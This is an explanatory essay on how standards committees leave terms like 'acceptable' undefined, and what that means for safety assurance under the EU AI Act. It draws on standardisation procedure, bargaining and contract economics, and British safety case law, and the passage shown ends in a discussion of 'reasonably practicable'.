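# Strategic ambiguity in consensus standards and its effect on AI safety assurance

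## Standards, consensus and legal force

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules or characteristics for a product, a process or an organisation, for repeated use by many people. Standards cover subjects as different as the size of a bolt and how a pacemaker manufacturer should manage risk. Committees write them by consensus. When members cannot agree on a precise rule, they sometimes settle for a loose one, such as a requirement that a product's risk be "acceptable", with no test for deciding whether it is. Strategic ambiguity is wording that drafters leave open on purpose because at least some of them prefer it to any precise text they could get agreed.

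Ambiguity in standards matters for AI largely because the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, states broad duties and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. How much assurance the public gets about an AI system therefore depends partly on how specific the standards are.

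### Who writes standards

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, publish standards for use worldwide. Their members are national bodies, one for each country. Europe has three standards organisations. CEN covers most subjects, CENELEC covers electrical technology and ETSI covers telecommunications. ETSI admits companies directly as members, while CEN and CENELEC, like ISO and IEC, work through national delegations.

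Experts from companies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups draft the standards. According to the European Commission's public guidance, an expert who wants to help write the European AI standards applies through a national standards body. These national bodies, rather than the experts, vote on the finished text. Under CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* guidance, each body gathers the views of industry, authorities and civil society in its country, usually through a national committee that mirrors the European one, and then casts a vote that should reflect the balance of those views. International associations can join ISO and IEC committees as "liaison" organisations, with the right to comment but not to vote.

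### From draft to vote

The joint ISO/IEC directives (2026) set out the stages of developing a standard. A project starts with a proposal, which needs the support of two-thirds of the participating national bodies that vote, and at least four or five of them must promise to supply experts. A working group writes a first draft. The whole committee then normally has eight weeks to comment on it, and must respond to every comment. Drafts continue to circulate this way until the chair judges that there is consensus.

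Every national body then has twelve weeks to comment and vote on the draft at the enquiry stage. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee makes technical changes in response to comments, it normally puts a final draft to a six-week vote with the same thresholds, and nobody can alter the technical content afterwards. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the final vote within 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year.

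The European procedure is similar. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a public enquiry lasts twelve weeks and a formal vote lasts eight. The committee may skip the formal vote if the enquiry result was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes. CEN approves a standard if it receives 55% of the votes cast and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all those voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71% of the weighted votes. For standards that the European Commission has requested, both organisations count the votes twice, once across all members and once across a core class of members whose count normally prevails. According to CEN's *Voting policy*, they adopted these separate rules to comply with a 2022 EU regulation. Once a European standard passes, national bodies generally have to publish or endorse it unchanged and withdraw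 any conflicting national standard. Most technical comments made at the formal vote are deferred to the next review, which can be five years away, so imprecise wording that survives the enquiry may stay in force for a long time.

ISO, IEC and CEN all formally define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to take account of everyone's views and "to reconcile any conflicting arguments". A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity".

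In ISO and IEC, the committee's leadership decides what counts as sustained opposition. The objectors must have raised the point at a minuted meeting and maintained it, with support from an important part of the affected interests. The leadership must then try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it does not have to succeed, because sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If doubt about consensus remains, a two-thirds vote can move the draft on, and the objectors can appeal. One company therefore cannot block a standard, but national bodies with just over a quarter of the votes can defeat a draft at the enquiry or the final vote. With that risk and the 36 months running, a chair has good reason to look for wording that the objectors will accept.

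A committee that cannot settle its technical disputes in time can publish a Technical Specification instead of resorting to loose wording. A Technical Specification ranks below a full standard and is meant for subjects on which agreement may come later.

### Shall, should and may

Only some sentences in a standard bind its user. In the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), "shall" marks a requirement, which a user has to meet to claim conformity, "should" a recommendation, and "may" a permission. Drafters keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature or conditions in a particular country. A provider that keeps no logs breaches the clause "the provider shall keep logs" but still conforms to "the provider should keep logs".

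Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), of the German occupational safety and standardisation body KAN, warn that judges could expect a company to have known and followed even the non-binding content of a standard. They advise standards committees to decide clearly whether each item is a requirement and to consider dropping it if it is not.

### How a voluntary document gains legal force

A standard has no legal force until a contract or law refers to it. EU product law refers to standards in a way that keeps them formally voluntary but gives companies a strong reason to follow them.

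The method, which officials call the New Approach, dates from 1985. EU product laws state only "essential requirements", meaning general obligations on safety and other public interests, and standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission described the process in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry into AI standards. The Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three European standardisation organisations, which draft a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard requested by the Commission to support an EU law. Commission officials may observe and advise, but they do not write the technical content. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and the request and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

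From then on, authorities presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to European Commission guidance, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority with doubts has to disprove conformity. A company can still ignore the standard and show compliance by other means, but it then has to make the whole case itself. The European Parliament and member states can object to a cited standard that falls short of the law, and the Commission can respond by restricting or withdrawing the citation.

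Two judgments have clarified the legal standing of these documents. *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016) concerned crushed rock that had cracked the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law" because it determines whether a product gets the presumption. The court also held that the standard has this legal effect even though companies may prove compliance in other ways.

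In the Public.Resource.Org case, the Court held that the Commission should have recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised toy safety standards, because their legal effects make them part of EU law (summarised in IPPT's *CJEU, 5 March 2024*, 2024). The Commission reads the judgment narrowly, and maintains that it does not cover drafts, minutes or standards that the Commission has not yet cited.

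These rulings make loose wording in standards more consequential. If a cited standard is part of EU law, a national court can in principle ask the Court of Justice what "acceptable" means in it. The standard in *James Elliott* was easier to interpret because it sorted the sulphur content of crushed rock into categories with maximum values and named a test method. The Court also noted that member states may not impose extra requirements on the marketing and use of construction products that meet a cited standard, so under such a law a national regulator cannot simply add a missing threshold.

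EU lawmakers saw part of this problem. In a recital to Regulation 1025/2012, which governs the standardisation system, the European Union (2012) stated that essential requirements "should be precisely defined" so that the standards organisations do not misinterpret them. This makes the legislature responsible for precision. When the legislature writes "acceptable" into the statute, the committee has to decide whether to make the word more precise.

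The regulation may soon be replaced. The Commission proposed a new one in October 2026, and Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of the advocacy group OpenForum Europe. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and allow wider use of specifications from other organisations. A shorter timetable would leave committees less time to argue over definitions. The new regulation was still a proposal in early December, when SBS, SMEunited and EBC, three associations that speak for small firms, used their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) to ask for stronger representation.

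Conformity assessment is the process of checking that a product meets the standard. In many cases the maker does this itself, and in others the law requires a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated. Passing the check does not always provide much assurance. If a clause requires "acceptable" risk and the maker meets a threshold it chose itself, an assessor may well find that the maker conforms, but readers of the certificate learn very little about how safe the product is.

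### Four things that people call vagueness

People call a standard "vague" to mean different things, some of which are more useful to a divided committee than others.

The clause "The operator may not restart the system after a fault" could forbid a restart, or it could mean that the operator is free to leave the system off. ISO/IEC class negative permissions like this as ambiguous and tell drafters to rewrite them, and an ISO leaflet advises removing ambiguities in general. A double meaning is usually an accident. Two camps could also agree to one on purpose, each expecting its own reading to win later, but both would risk losing.

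The requirement "The provider shall reduce risk to an acceptable level" is easy to understand, but it contains no threshold, so nobody can tell from it when the provider has done enough. "Acceptable" is an undefined term here, meaning a word or phrase in a requirement for which the document gives no test of whether a product or company satisfies it. Undefined terms are the form of ambiguity best suited to strategic use, because each committee member can vote for the clause with a different threshold in mind, even though requirements must be verifiable under the ISO/IEC drafting rules.

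A standard can also omit a requirement. For example, "The provider shall test the system before release" creates no duty to test again after an update. A committee may leave out such a duty to avoid a fight, so an omission can be strategic too, but under EU law it has a different effect from an undefined term. The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and a cited AI standard will carry an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the AI Act. If the annex shows that a legal requirement isn't covered, the company has to prove compliance with the law directly. If a clause covers the requirement but contains an undefined term, the annex still lists it, and the presumption then seems to protect whatever threshold the company chose, unless the Commission spots the problem and refuses or restricts the citation.

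Finally, a standard may offer a choice among permitted options, as in "The device shall encrypt its traffic with method A or method B." Both methods are precise and an assessor can check either one, but two conforming devices may be unable to exchange data. ISO and IEC allow several options where, for example, laws or climates differ between countries. Options can also be strategic, because they let a committee approve a standard without choosing between rival technologies. The usual remedy is a profile, a later document that picks one set of options so that products work together or buyers can compare them.

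The way to fix an ambiguity in a standard depends on whether drafters created it by accident or on purpose. CEN-CENELEC can issue a corrigendum, a short correcting document, for an ambiguity that drafters "inadvertently introduced" and that could lead to wrong or unsafe use of the standard. Wording that a committee left open deliberately does not qualify. Changing it requires an amendment or a new edition, which goes through the same procedure as the original text and needs the agreement of many of the national bodies that could not agree on precise wording before.

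## Why committees leave terms undefined

On paper, ISO and IEC forbid undefined terms in requirements. They define a requirement as a statement of "objectively verifiable criteria" and tell committees to include only requirements that can be verified. Drafters may not write "sufficiently strong" or "of adequate strength", because both phrases are subjective. They also may not specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless they know of a test that can check the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace that test. The 2018 ISO/IEC edition has the same clause in the same words.

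Committees nevertheless publish requirements that contain "acceptable", "appropriate" or "adequate" without a test for meeting them. One reason is that the drafting rules are weakly enforced. ISO/IEC make each committee's secretariat responsible for ensuring that members follow the directives, but the secretariat must also use its "utmost endeavour" to finish the work early, and must propose cancelling projects that run far over time or lack support. A secretary who removes "adequate" shortly before a vote may reopen an argument that members had settled by agreeing on the word. ISO/IEC recommend, but do not require, that committees set up an editing group to check drafts against the drafting rules.

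Committees can also leave a term undefined while technically following the rule that requirements must be verifiable. "The beam shall be sufficiently strong" breaks this rule, but a committee can instead write "The manufacturer shall document its criteria for sufficient strength", which arguably complies because an assessor can verify that the document exists. The manufacturer then makes the subjective judgement of what strength is sufficient.

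Another drafting rule also tempts committees to leave terms undefined. ISO/IEC want requirements to describe performance rather than design wherever possible, so that makers stay free to find new solutions. In their example, a standard should require a table to meet stated criteria for stability and strength under stated conditions, rather than to have four wooden legs. Those conditions are hard to write, and ISO/IEC warn that performance testing can be complicated, costly and slow. A committee that agrees on the goal but never on the conditions is left with a requirement such as "The table shall be stable", in which "stable" is undefined.

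### How a number turns into an adjective

Suppose a committee is writing a standard for systems that stop a factory robot when a person comes near. Two invented firms sell such systems, Alder using cameras and Birch using radar. An expert from Alder proposes that the system "shall detect at least 99% of people standing still in good light". Alder's cameras easily meet this requirement, but Birch's radar is poor at detecting people who stand still, so Birch would have to redesign its product.

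Birch's expert objects and proposes a test that radar passes and cameras fail, in which people walk through smoke. Formally, neither expert speaks for a company, because national bodies appoint ISO/IEC experts to serve in a personal capacity. But a working group operates by consensus, so the objection counts from the start. If other radar makers support Birch, the chair may face sustained opposition. Overriding it is possible, but risky if the radar makers can persuade enough national bodies to defeat the draft.

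The chair has several options, but most have serious drawbacks. Adopting Birch's test would make Alder the objector. Permitting either test would require the committee to write and defend two test methods. Dropping the clause would leave an obvious gap in a safety standard, and publishing a Technical Specification instead would give the document a lower rank. Then somebody suggests "The system shall reliably detect people." Alder's expert can report that cameras conform, and Birch's can report the same about radar. The 99% figure may remain as an example in a non-binding annex.

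The chair has a lot of influence over whether a committee leaves a term undefined. For *Who influences standardisation processes?*, Ingvarson (2025) spent about 300 hours as a participating member of ISO, CEN and Swedish groups, mostly on risk management and security. Ingvarson found that the chair "owns the agenda", and so can steer what the group discusses and when it stops. In one ISO group with 49 active participants, ten people made 72% of the contributions. A chair may therefore need to satisfy only a few persistent people to get a sentence accepted.

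The Alder and Birch story is a reconstruction from the rules, and Ingvarson does not report a case where a group replaced a number with an adjective. Economists have studied the underlying conflict more closely, but mainly to explain why standards take so long.

### Models of a divided committee

Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model a committee as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up. Two firms each sponsor a proposal, and each firm knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. The contest ends when one firm concedes. If the winning proposal has quality *q*, the winner receives *Wq* and the loser receives the smaller amount *Lq*. Until then both receive nothing. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as

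v = (W − L) / L

which is the winner's advantage as a proportion of what the loser gets.

A firm with a better proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer, and in equilibrium the better proposal wins. But holding out causes delay, which grows with v, the winner's extra payoff as a fraction of the loser's. For example, suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the losing proposal has quality 0.5. In the model, a fraction 0.75^v of the payoffs then remains after the delay. Delay therefore destroys about 6% of the value if the winner gets 20% more than the loser (v = 0.2), 25% if it gets twice as much (v = 1), and 58% if it gets four times as much (v = 3). Farrell and Simcoe find that when vested interests are strong, the firms can do better on average if the committee picks a proposal at random, or if a neutral member breaks the deadlock.

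*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) examines whether vested interests slow down committees, using the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards. The IETF began as a largely academic and government group, but the private sector's share of participants rose from roughly half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. For each working group, Simcoe calculated the percentage of organisations on its mailing list with a .com or .net address, a measure nicknamed the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

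Commercial groups might be slower than academic ones simply because they handle harder technology, so Simcoe used a second type of IETF document as a control. The IETF also publishes informational and experimental papers, which go through the same review, often in the same working group, but carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial participation slows down standards but not these papers, the likely cause is conflict over which companies benefit.

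In a sample of 773 standards and 393 control papers, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the controls. Commercial participation grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies around eight extra months for a typical standard, when the average was just over two years. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe compared documents only within the same working group. It rose to 12.3 days, with much more uncertainty, after a correction for drafts that might have switched between the two types during review. The effect was largest for the protocols closest to users' applications, where technology was changing fastest and companies had proprietary products to protect.

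The evidence is good for an observational study, but the suit-to-beard ratio is an indirect measure of conflict, and IETF working groups don't put drafts to a vote of national bodies. More importantly here, Simcoe measured time but not the precision of the finished standards. The theory doesn't address precision either. Farrell and Simcoe assume that compromise is impossible, although they acknowledge that many real standards include "vendor specific options". Simcoe's model allows for concessions, such as technical compromises or cheaper patent licences, and predicts excessive delay when firms have conflicting interests and concessions are costly. But the committee still ends up choosing one member's technology.

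To explain vagueness, such a model has to include a text that leaves the dispute unresolved and that both sides could sign today. It also has to specify what that text is worth to each side, which depends on who will later decide what the vague word means. This could be the company itself, an assessor or a court.

### When the vague text wins

We now return to Alder and Birch, using invented payoffs in arbitrary units. We include the factory workers the standard is meant to protect, although they have no vote.

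| Outcome | Alder | Birch | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise text A (standing still, good light) | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Precise text B (walking through smoke) | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Vague text ("reliably detect") | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| No standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the text is vague, each firm can keep its product as it is and claim conformity. It earns less than it would if the committee had adopted its preferred definition, because its rival can make the same claim and customers learn less from the claim.

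Each firm would rather accept the other's text than have no standard, but each can hold out for its own, Alder for text A and Birch for text B. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 6.5 to each of them on average, minus whatever they lose through delay. If delay destroys a fraction d of the value, fighting is worth 6.5 × (1 − d). The vague text is worth 6 immediately, so both firms prefer it if they expect delay to destroy more than about 8% of the value. Here v is about 2.3, and with a losing proposal of quality 0.5, as before, the expected loss in the Farrell and Simcoe model is nearly half, well above that threshold.

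The vague text wins even though a precise text would be worth more to the two firms together, 13 units against 12. Alder could pay Birch 3.5 to accept text A, leaving each with 6.5. Farrell and Simcoe note that standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because they may raise problems under competition law. A coin toss would also give each firm 6.5 on average, but a committee may find it hard to commit to one, and companies might not adopt a standard chosen that way. The example therefore differs from the models in which leaving a term open is the efficient choice.

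The workers fare worst under the compromise, getting 1 unit instead of 6. They might get more than 6 under a text requiring both tests. But neither firm would propose that text if it forced both to redesign their products and left each with 2 units.

Under other assumptions, the firms might not agree on a vague text. If delay halves the value, fighting is worth 3.25 to each firm, and neither will sign a vague text worth less than that. This is probably the usual situation when products have to fit together. "The device shall use a suitable plug" is worth almost nothing, because a plug that doesn't fit the socket is useless. One would therefore expect committees on compatibility to fight for longer or permit several options, and vague wording to be more common in standards on safety or management. A vague text also loses value if an outside body refuses to accept it. If the European Commission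 declined to cite a standard because of the word "reliably", neither firm would get the presumption of conformity, and the value of the vague text might drop from 6 to 1 or 2. If Birch cannot gather enough support to threaten the vote, Alder has no need to compromise and gets text A.

Optimism, by contrast, makes vague text more attractive. Suppose Alder expects assessors to read "reliably" in a way that favours cameras, and Birch expects them to read it in a way that favours radar. Each then values the vague text at more than 6, and at least one of them is wrong. They will find out after publication, when the text is much harder to change.

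### Agreement without a shared meaning

In the bargaining account, firms settle for vague wording, but some scholars of organisational communication see it more favourably. Eisenberg argued in 1984 that ambiguity can help people with different aims act together. *The Burden of Ambiguity* (Edenfield, 2018) summarises the idea as "unified diversity", in which people agree on an abstraction and keep their own interpretations of it. Edenfield also lists less attractive uses that Eisenberg and a later co-author identified, such as shielding powerful people and letting speakers deny having meant something once it becomes inconvenient. For example, a firm that voted for "reliably" can truthfully say that it never agreed to 99%.

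*Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests* (Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw, 2010) reports a three-year study of a British business school pursuing the goal of "internationalisation", which different groups in the school interpreted according to their own interests. In 2001 the school set up a group to develop a strategy and work out how to carry it out, but the meaning of the goal did not become clearer over time. The study found four ways of talking about the goal, some asserting a group's own interests and others accommodating those of the wider school, and all four persisted. People moved between them and still managed to act collectively, at least temporarily.

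So people can cooperate for some time without agreeing on what a word means. This supports part of Eisenberg's argument but is a fairly weak test of the rest. Jarzabkowski and colleagues chose the school because its goal was already ambiguous, and they had no comparable school with a precise goal, so they cannot show that the staff cooperated because of the ambiguity. The goal was also an aspiration, whereas people who did not help write a standard must be able to use it to decide whether a product passes.

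Edenfield's own research is closer to that situation because it deals with documents meant to regulate behaviour. Edenfield spent two years studying a cooperative pub whose staff and board members managed it and wrote its rules together. The job descriptions were vague, which made key posts dysfunctional and contributed to a crisis. The lead bartender, for example, was to "act as pseudo-manager" and answered to both the board and the workers' collective. The bylaws were also vague, but this helped, because members could reinterpret the cooperative's goals and make changes it needed to become solvent.

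Edenfield concludes that the effect of ambiguity depends partly on whether a text addresses an individual or the whole group, and whether its subject is concrete or abstract. A study of one pub cannot establish much about ISO, but a requirement in a safety standard looks more like a job description than a bylaw, since it tells a particular company to do a particular thing. A standard's introduction or statement of aims is closer to a bylaw, and vagueness there probably does less harm.

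### Causes other than bargaining

Committees also leave terms such as "appropriate" undefined for reasons that have little to do with rival interests, so the ambiguity is not always strategic.

Sometimes a committee leaves a term undefined because nobody knows what to write. It may want a system to cope with situations its designers did not foresee, but it can hardly list those situations in a test. Under the verifiability rule, the committee should leave such a requirement out. But many members will feel that a loose duty to be robust is better than no duty at all, and they may be right.

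A wide scope also makes terms hard to define. If one standard applies to a hospital, a bank and a toy maker, no single threshold is likely to suit all of them. ISO/IEC accept that exhaustive performance requirements are impractical for most complex items. They prefer that suppliers provide a list of performance data, and where a supplier has to state a value, the standard must specify how to measure it. They do not allow this approach for health and safety requirements, so under their own rules a wide scope does not justify writing "acceptable" in a safety standard, though it may well explain why committees do so.

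Deadlines can also leave terms undefined. Ingvarson observed that when time runs short, groups may force a discussion to a close, and members may decide without having considered every aspect or fully understood the issue. Some of the resulting vagueness is just poor drafting. Ingvarson saw guidelines whose main authors lacked the necessary writing skills. Participants who were not fluent in English made up about a quarter of the ISO group but contributed only 9% of the interventions, so some objections to unclear wording may never have been raised. Members may also use up a meeting on minor points, intentionally or not, which benefits a firm that wants no threshold if the group then runs out of time to discuss one. Ingvarson attended only online meetings, in a field with fewer commercial incentives for hidden agendas than technical products have, so deliberate stalling could be more common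 elsewhere.

Finally, some terms involve a value judgement that committee members do not want to make, such as how much risk of injury workers should bear so that a machine costs less. An engineer can estimate the risk and the cost but has no special authority to say which trade-off is right, and may not want to be known as the person who put a number on it. Leaving "acceptable" undefined passes the decision to a legislature or regulator or, if neither takes it up, to the company selling the machine. This is deliberate and can count as strategic ambiguity, even if nobody profits from it. The motive is plausible but hard to document, because people seldom write in a comment form that a question makes them uncomfortable.

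### A test for deliberateness

One can judge whether a committee left a term undefined on purpose by asking whether precise text was available, whether someone proposed it and the committee removed it, and who benefited from the ambiguity.

If a usable test existed when the committee was drafting, perhaps in an older national standard, a scientific paper or a customer's purchasing rules, the committee could have written precise text. If no such test existed, missing knowledge better explains why the term was left undefined, whoever happened to benefit. The exception is a test that a company has developed privately. A firm is bargaining if it tells the committee that nobody can measure detection rates while measuring them in its own laboratory.

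If a committee rejected precise text, such as a numerical threshold, its responses to comments should record this, but outsiders often cannot see them. The committee drafting the AI Act standards, for instance, keeps its minutes closed. The next best method is to compare the public enquiry draft with the published standard, but this misses numbers that the working group removed earlier and numbers that nobody proposed because everyone knew who would object.

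Judging who gained needs the most caution, because almost any wording helps somebody. Birch's expert may sincerely believe that a test in good light is a bad test for a smoky factory. The evidence of deliberate ambiguity is much stronger if Birch's product would have failed the deleted test and Birch then opposed every other precise test that its product would have failed. If the committee had a workable test, removed it after such opposition and replaced it with "reliably", deliberate ambiguity is the best explanation. If a test existed but nothing shows that anyone proposed it, haste, wide scope or an unwillingness to judge values could explain the wording equally well.

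Later editions can help distinguish these causes. A committee that left a term undefined because it lacked knowledge or time should be able to add a threshold once researchers have developed a good test and the deadline has passed. If members propose that test at the next revision and the same firms object again, a lack of knowledge or time no longer explains why the term is still undefined.

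## When it pays to leave a term undefined

A committee can leave a term undefined for selfish reasons and still make the right choice. Precise rules take time and money to write, and they can become outdated, especially when a technology is changing quickly. If a term is left undefined, companies and regulators can wait until they know more to work out what the requirement means.

### What precision costs

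Kaplow (1992) set out the economics of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards*. Legal scholars use the word "standard" differently from engineers. They call "do not drive above 55 miles per hour" a rule and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" a standard. A technical standard can contain both kinds of clause, so "precise rules" and "undefined terms" are clearer names for them.

Kaplow distinguishes precise rules from undefined terms by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a precise rule before people act, while a court does it for an undefined term afterwards. Until the court decides, anyone who wants to comply has to guess or pay for advice. A precise rule therefore costs more to write, but an undefined term costs more each time someone applies it. Precision is worth the expense when thousands of people face the same situation, because one investigation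 by the lawmaker replaces thousands of smaller ones. It is less worthwhile when situations are rare or very varied, since the lawmaker would have to study cases that may never arise.

Kaplow treats a rule's level of detail as separate from its precision. A speed limit that varies with the weather and the type of road is more complicated than a single number, but still precise. So a committee's objection that no single threshold suits both a hospital and a toy maker is a good argument against using one threshold, but a weaker argument against writing a separate threshold for each.

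A simplified version of the comparison, with a separate term for technical change, fits on one line. An undefined term is the cheaper choice when

D + L > n × i

Here D is the extra cost of drafting a precise rule, and L is the expected loss from that rule becoming wrong before the committee revises it. On the other side, n is the number of times people apply the clause, and i is the extra cost of interpreting the undefined term each time.

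Two invented clauses, one on the strength of ladders and one on software that detects people near a machine, differ only in how likely a precise rule is to become wrong. Makers apply each clause to 10,000 products, and interpreting an undefined term costs €1,000 per product. A precise rule costs an extra €2 million to draft, and a wrong one would cause €20 million of losses.

| | Ladders | Detection software |
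|---|---|---|
| Chance that the precise rule becomes wrong | 5% | 60% |
| Expected loss, L | €1 million | €12 million |
| Total cost of the precise rule, D + L | €3 million | €14 million |
| Cost of interpreting the undefined term, n × i | €10 million | €10 million |
| Cheaper choice | Precise rule | Undefined term |

With these numbers, the undefined term wins once the chance of the rule becoming wrong exceeds 40%.

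Heavy use can still favour leaving a term undefined, because a wrong rule does more damage the more people use it. A loss of €20 million across 10,000 products is €2,000 per product. With a million products, the drafting cost per product would be close to zero, and the choice would depend on whether the expected loss per product exceeds the cost of interpretation. For the detection software, the expected loss is €1,200 and interpretation costs €1,000, so leaving the term undefined would still be cheaper.

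The inequality leaves out the possibility that companies interpret an undefined term in their own favour. If such readings cost the public an average of €500 per product, the undefined detection clause costs €15 million in total, and the precise rule is once again the cheaper option. This small change in the assumptions reverses the result, and nobody on a real committee would know the figure.

An undefined term costs less when makers can share an interpretation of it. Suppose an authority publishes its reading of the ladder clause after the first 500 products, and the other 9,500 makers then spend only €100 each. Interpretation now costs €1.45 million instead of €10 million, and the undefined term is cheaper than the precise rule even for ladders. Kaplow also recognises that precedent can give an undefined term the content of a rule. The saving depends on the authority publishing a good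 interpretation and on makers following it.

Committee members spend meeting and staff time drafting definitions, while the work of interpreting undefined terms falls mostly on people outside the committee. A committee may therefore give that later work less weight than society as a whole would. Even without the bargaining between rival firms, committees would then tend to leave too many terms undefined.

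### Leaving out what a court could check

Contract theory offers another argument for leaving terms undefined. *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) argues that a gap is often part of a well-designed contract, whereas economists had traditionally attributed gaps to the cost of writing contracts or to people's limited foresight. When a court cannot verify some of what the parties do, it is often best to leave other conduct unspecified too, even if a court could verify it.

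Suppose a hospital hires a firm to maintain its scanners. Careful maintenance costs the firm €20,000 a year more than careless maintenance and is worth €50,000 more to the hospital. A court could easily verify what the hospital paid, but neither side could prove how careful the firm had been. If the contract fixes the whole payment, the firm is paid the same either way and has no financial reason to take care. If the contract leaves part of the payment to the hospital's discretion, the hospital can promise a €30,000 bonus for a careful year. The firm then gains €10,000 by taking care, and the hospital gains €20,000.

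But the hospital could keep the bonus after a careful year. In a one-off deal it would, and the firm, expecting this, would be careless. Suppose instead that after each year there is a probability δ of another, and that the firm will never take care again once the hospital breaks its promise. Keeping the bonus then saves €30,000 now but forfeits €20,000 in every later year, an expected loss of €20,000 × δ / (1 − δ). The hospital does better by paying if δ is above 0.6. The expected loss is €20,000 when δ is 0.5 and €80,000 when δ is 0.8.

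The argument therefore assumes that one party can respond after seeing what the other did, and that it has a reason to respond as promised. The most familiar reason is that the two parties expect to deal with each other again.

*Strategic Incomplete Contracts* (Erkal, Wu and Roe, 2014) tested this in a laboratory. Buyers offered sellers contracts for a good of variable quality, and a computer enforced any quality level that it could verify. When it could verify every level, 81% of trades used complete contracts, and nearly half reached the most efficient quality. In another treatment, the computer could verify only a few levels, as an inspector might detect a defective product but miss finer differences in quality. With a 0.8 chance of another round, about 65% of these trades used contracts that left out even the levels the computer could have enforced for free. With a 0.5 chance, most trades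 still used complete contracts, and incomplete ones performed no better and exposed both sides to more uncertainty.

The buyers' discretion had limits even when it helped. Buyers tended not to pay promised bonuses that were too large to be credible, and sellers cut quality when the promised bonus was too small. The model behind the experiment implies that leaving out a verifiable term helps only if the available tests fall well short of the quality the parties want. When a test comes close to measuring that quality, the parties should write the test into the contract.

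There is also some evidence from real contracts. Sanga (2018), in *Incomplete Contracts*, examined executive contracts at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. In California, where courts will not enforce an agreement not to join a competitor, firms paid departing executives in discretionary instalments, which gave the executives a reason to stay away from competitors anyway. Outside California, where such agreements are valid, the same firms paid upfront and kept no discretion. Comparing the same firms in both settings makes it less likely that company culture explains the difference. But the arrangement served the parties by getting around a legal limit, which can harm people outside the contract whom such a limit exists to protect. Sanga (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, suggested that stopping it would take something stronger, such as a prohibition.

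In the scanner example, the hospital keeps discretion over its own payment so that it can reward the firm's care. The equivalent in safety regulation would be an inspector who can decide how often to visit a company or whether to approve its next product. The example does not support a clause in a safety standard that lets the company choose its own threshold for "acceptable" risk, because that clause gives discretion to the party whose care is hard to verify.

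A related argument applies more directly to companies. The economist Rasmusen gives the example of a salesman whose pay depends on sales volume. Because nobody can observe how much time he spends helping colleagues, he spends none, and a contract without the sales clause might be better. Similarly, a standard that requires a product to detect 99% of people standing in good light could lead its maker to tune it for good light and neglect its performance in smoke. This is a serious objection to a narrow test, but removing the test helps only if the maker has some other reason to care about smoke, such as its reputation or the threat of a lawsuit.

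Choi and Baker (2020) point out that formal adjudication often uncovers evidence that other market participants can use to decide how to treat a company. They suggest this may explain why parties write vague duties such as "best efforts" into their contracts. A dispute over such a phrase requires evidence about what a company did, and customers who were not in court can learn from it. That benefit disappears if the parties settle privately or nobody sues.

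### "Reasonably practicable" in British law

British safety law provides one of the longest tests of an undefined term, "reasonably practicable". The leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board, reached the Court of Appeal in 1949 after a miner died when an underground roadway collapsed. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary by an English legal advice charity, the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road. An owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been "reasonably practicable".

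The Act did not define "reasonably practicable". The law digest *Edwards v National Coal Board* reproduces Lord Justice Asquith's method for applying the term. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. An encyclopedia entry with the same title adds that the Board had to shore up only the roadways that required it. The Board had to assess the risk to know which ones did, and it had not done so.

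This made the phrase much more definite, but Asquith gave no ratio at which disproportion becomes gross. Suppose props cost £60,000 and remove a 1% chance of a death that an analyst values at £2 million. The expected benefit is £20,000, a third of the cost, and lawyers could argue the case either way. Later judges did not all use the same formula. According to *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a discussion among safety professionals, the House of Lords dropped the word "grossly" in a similar mining case, Marshall v Gotham, in 1954.

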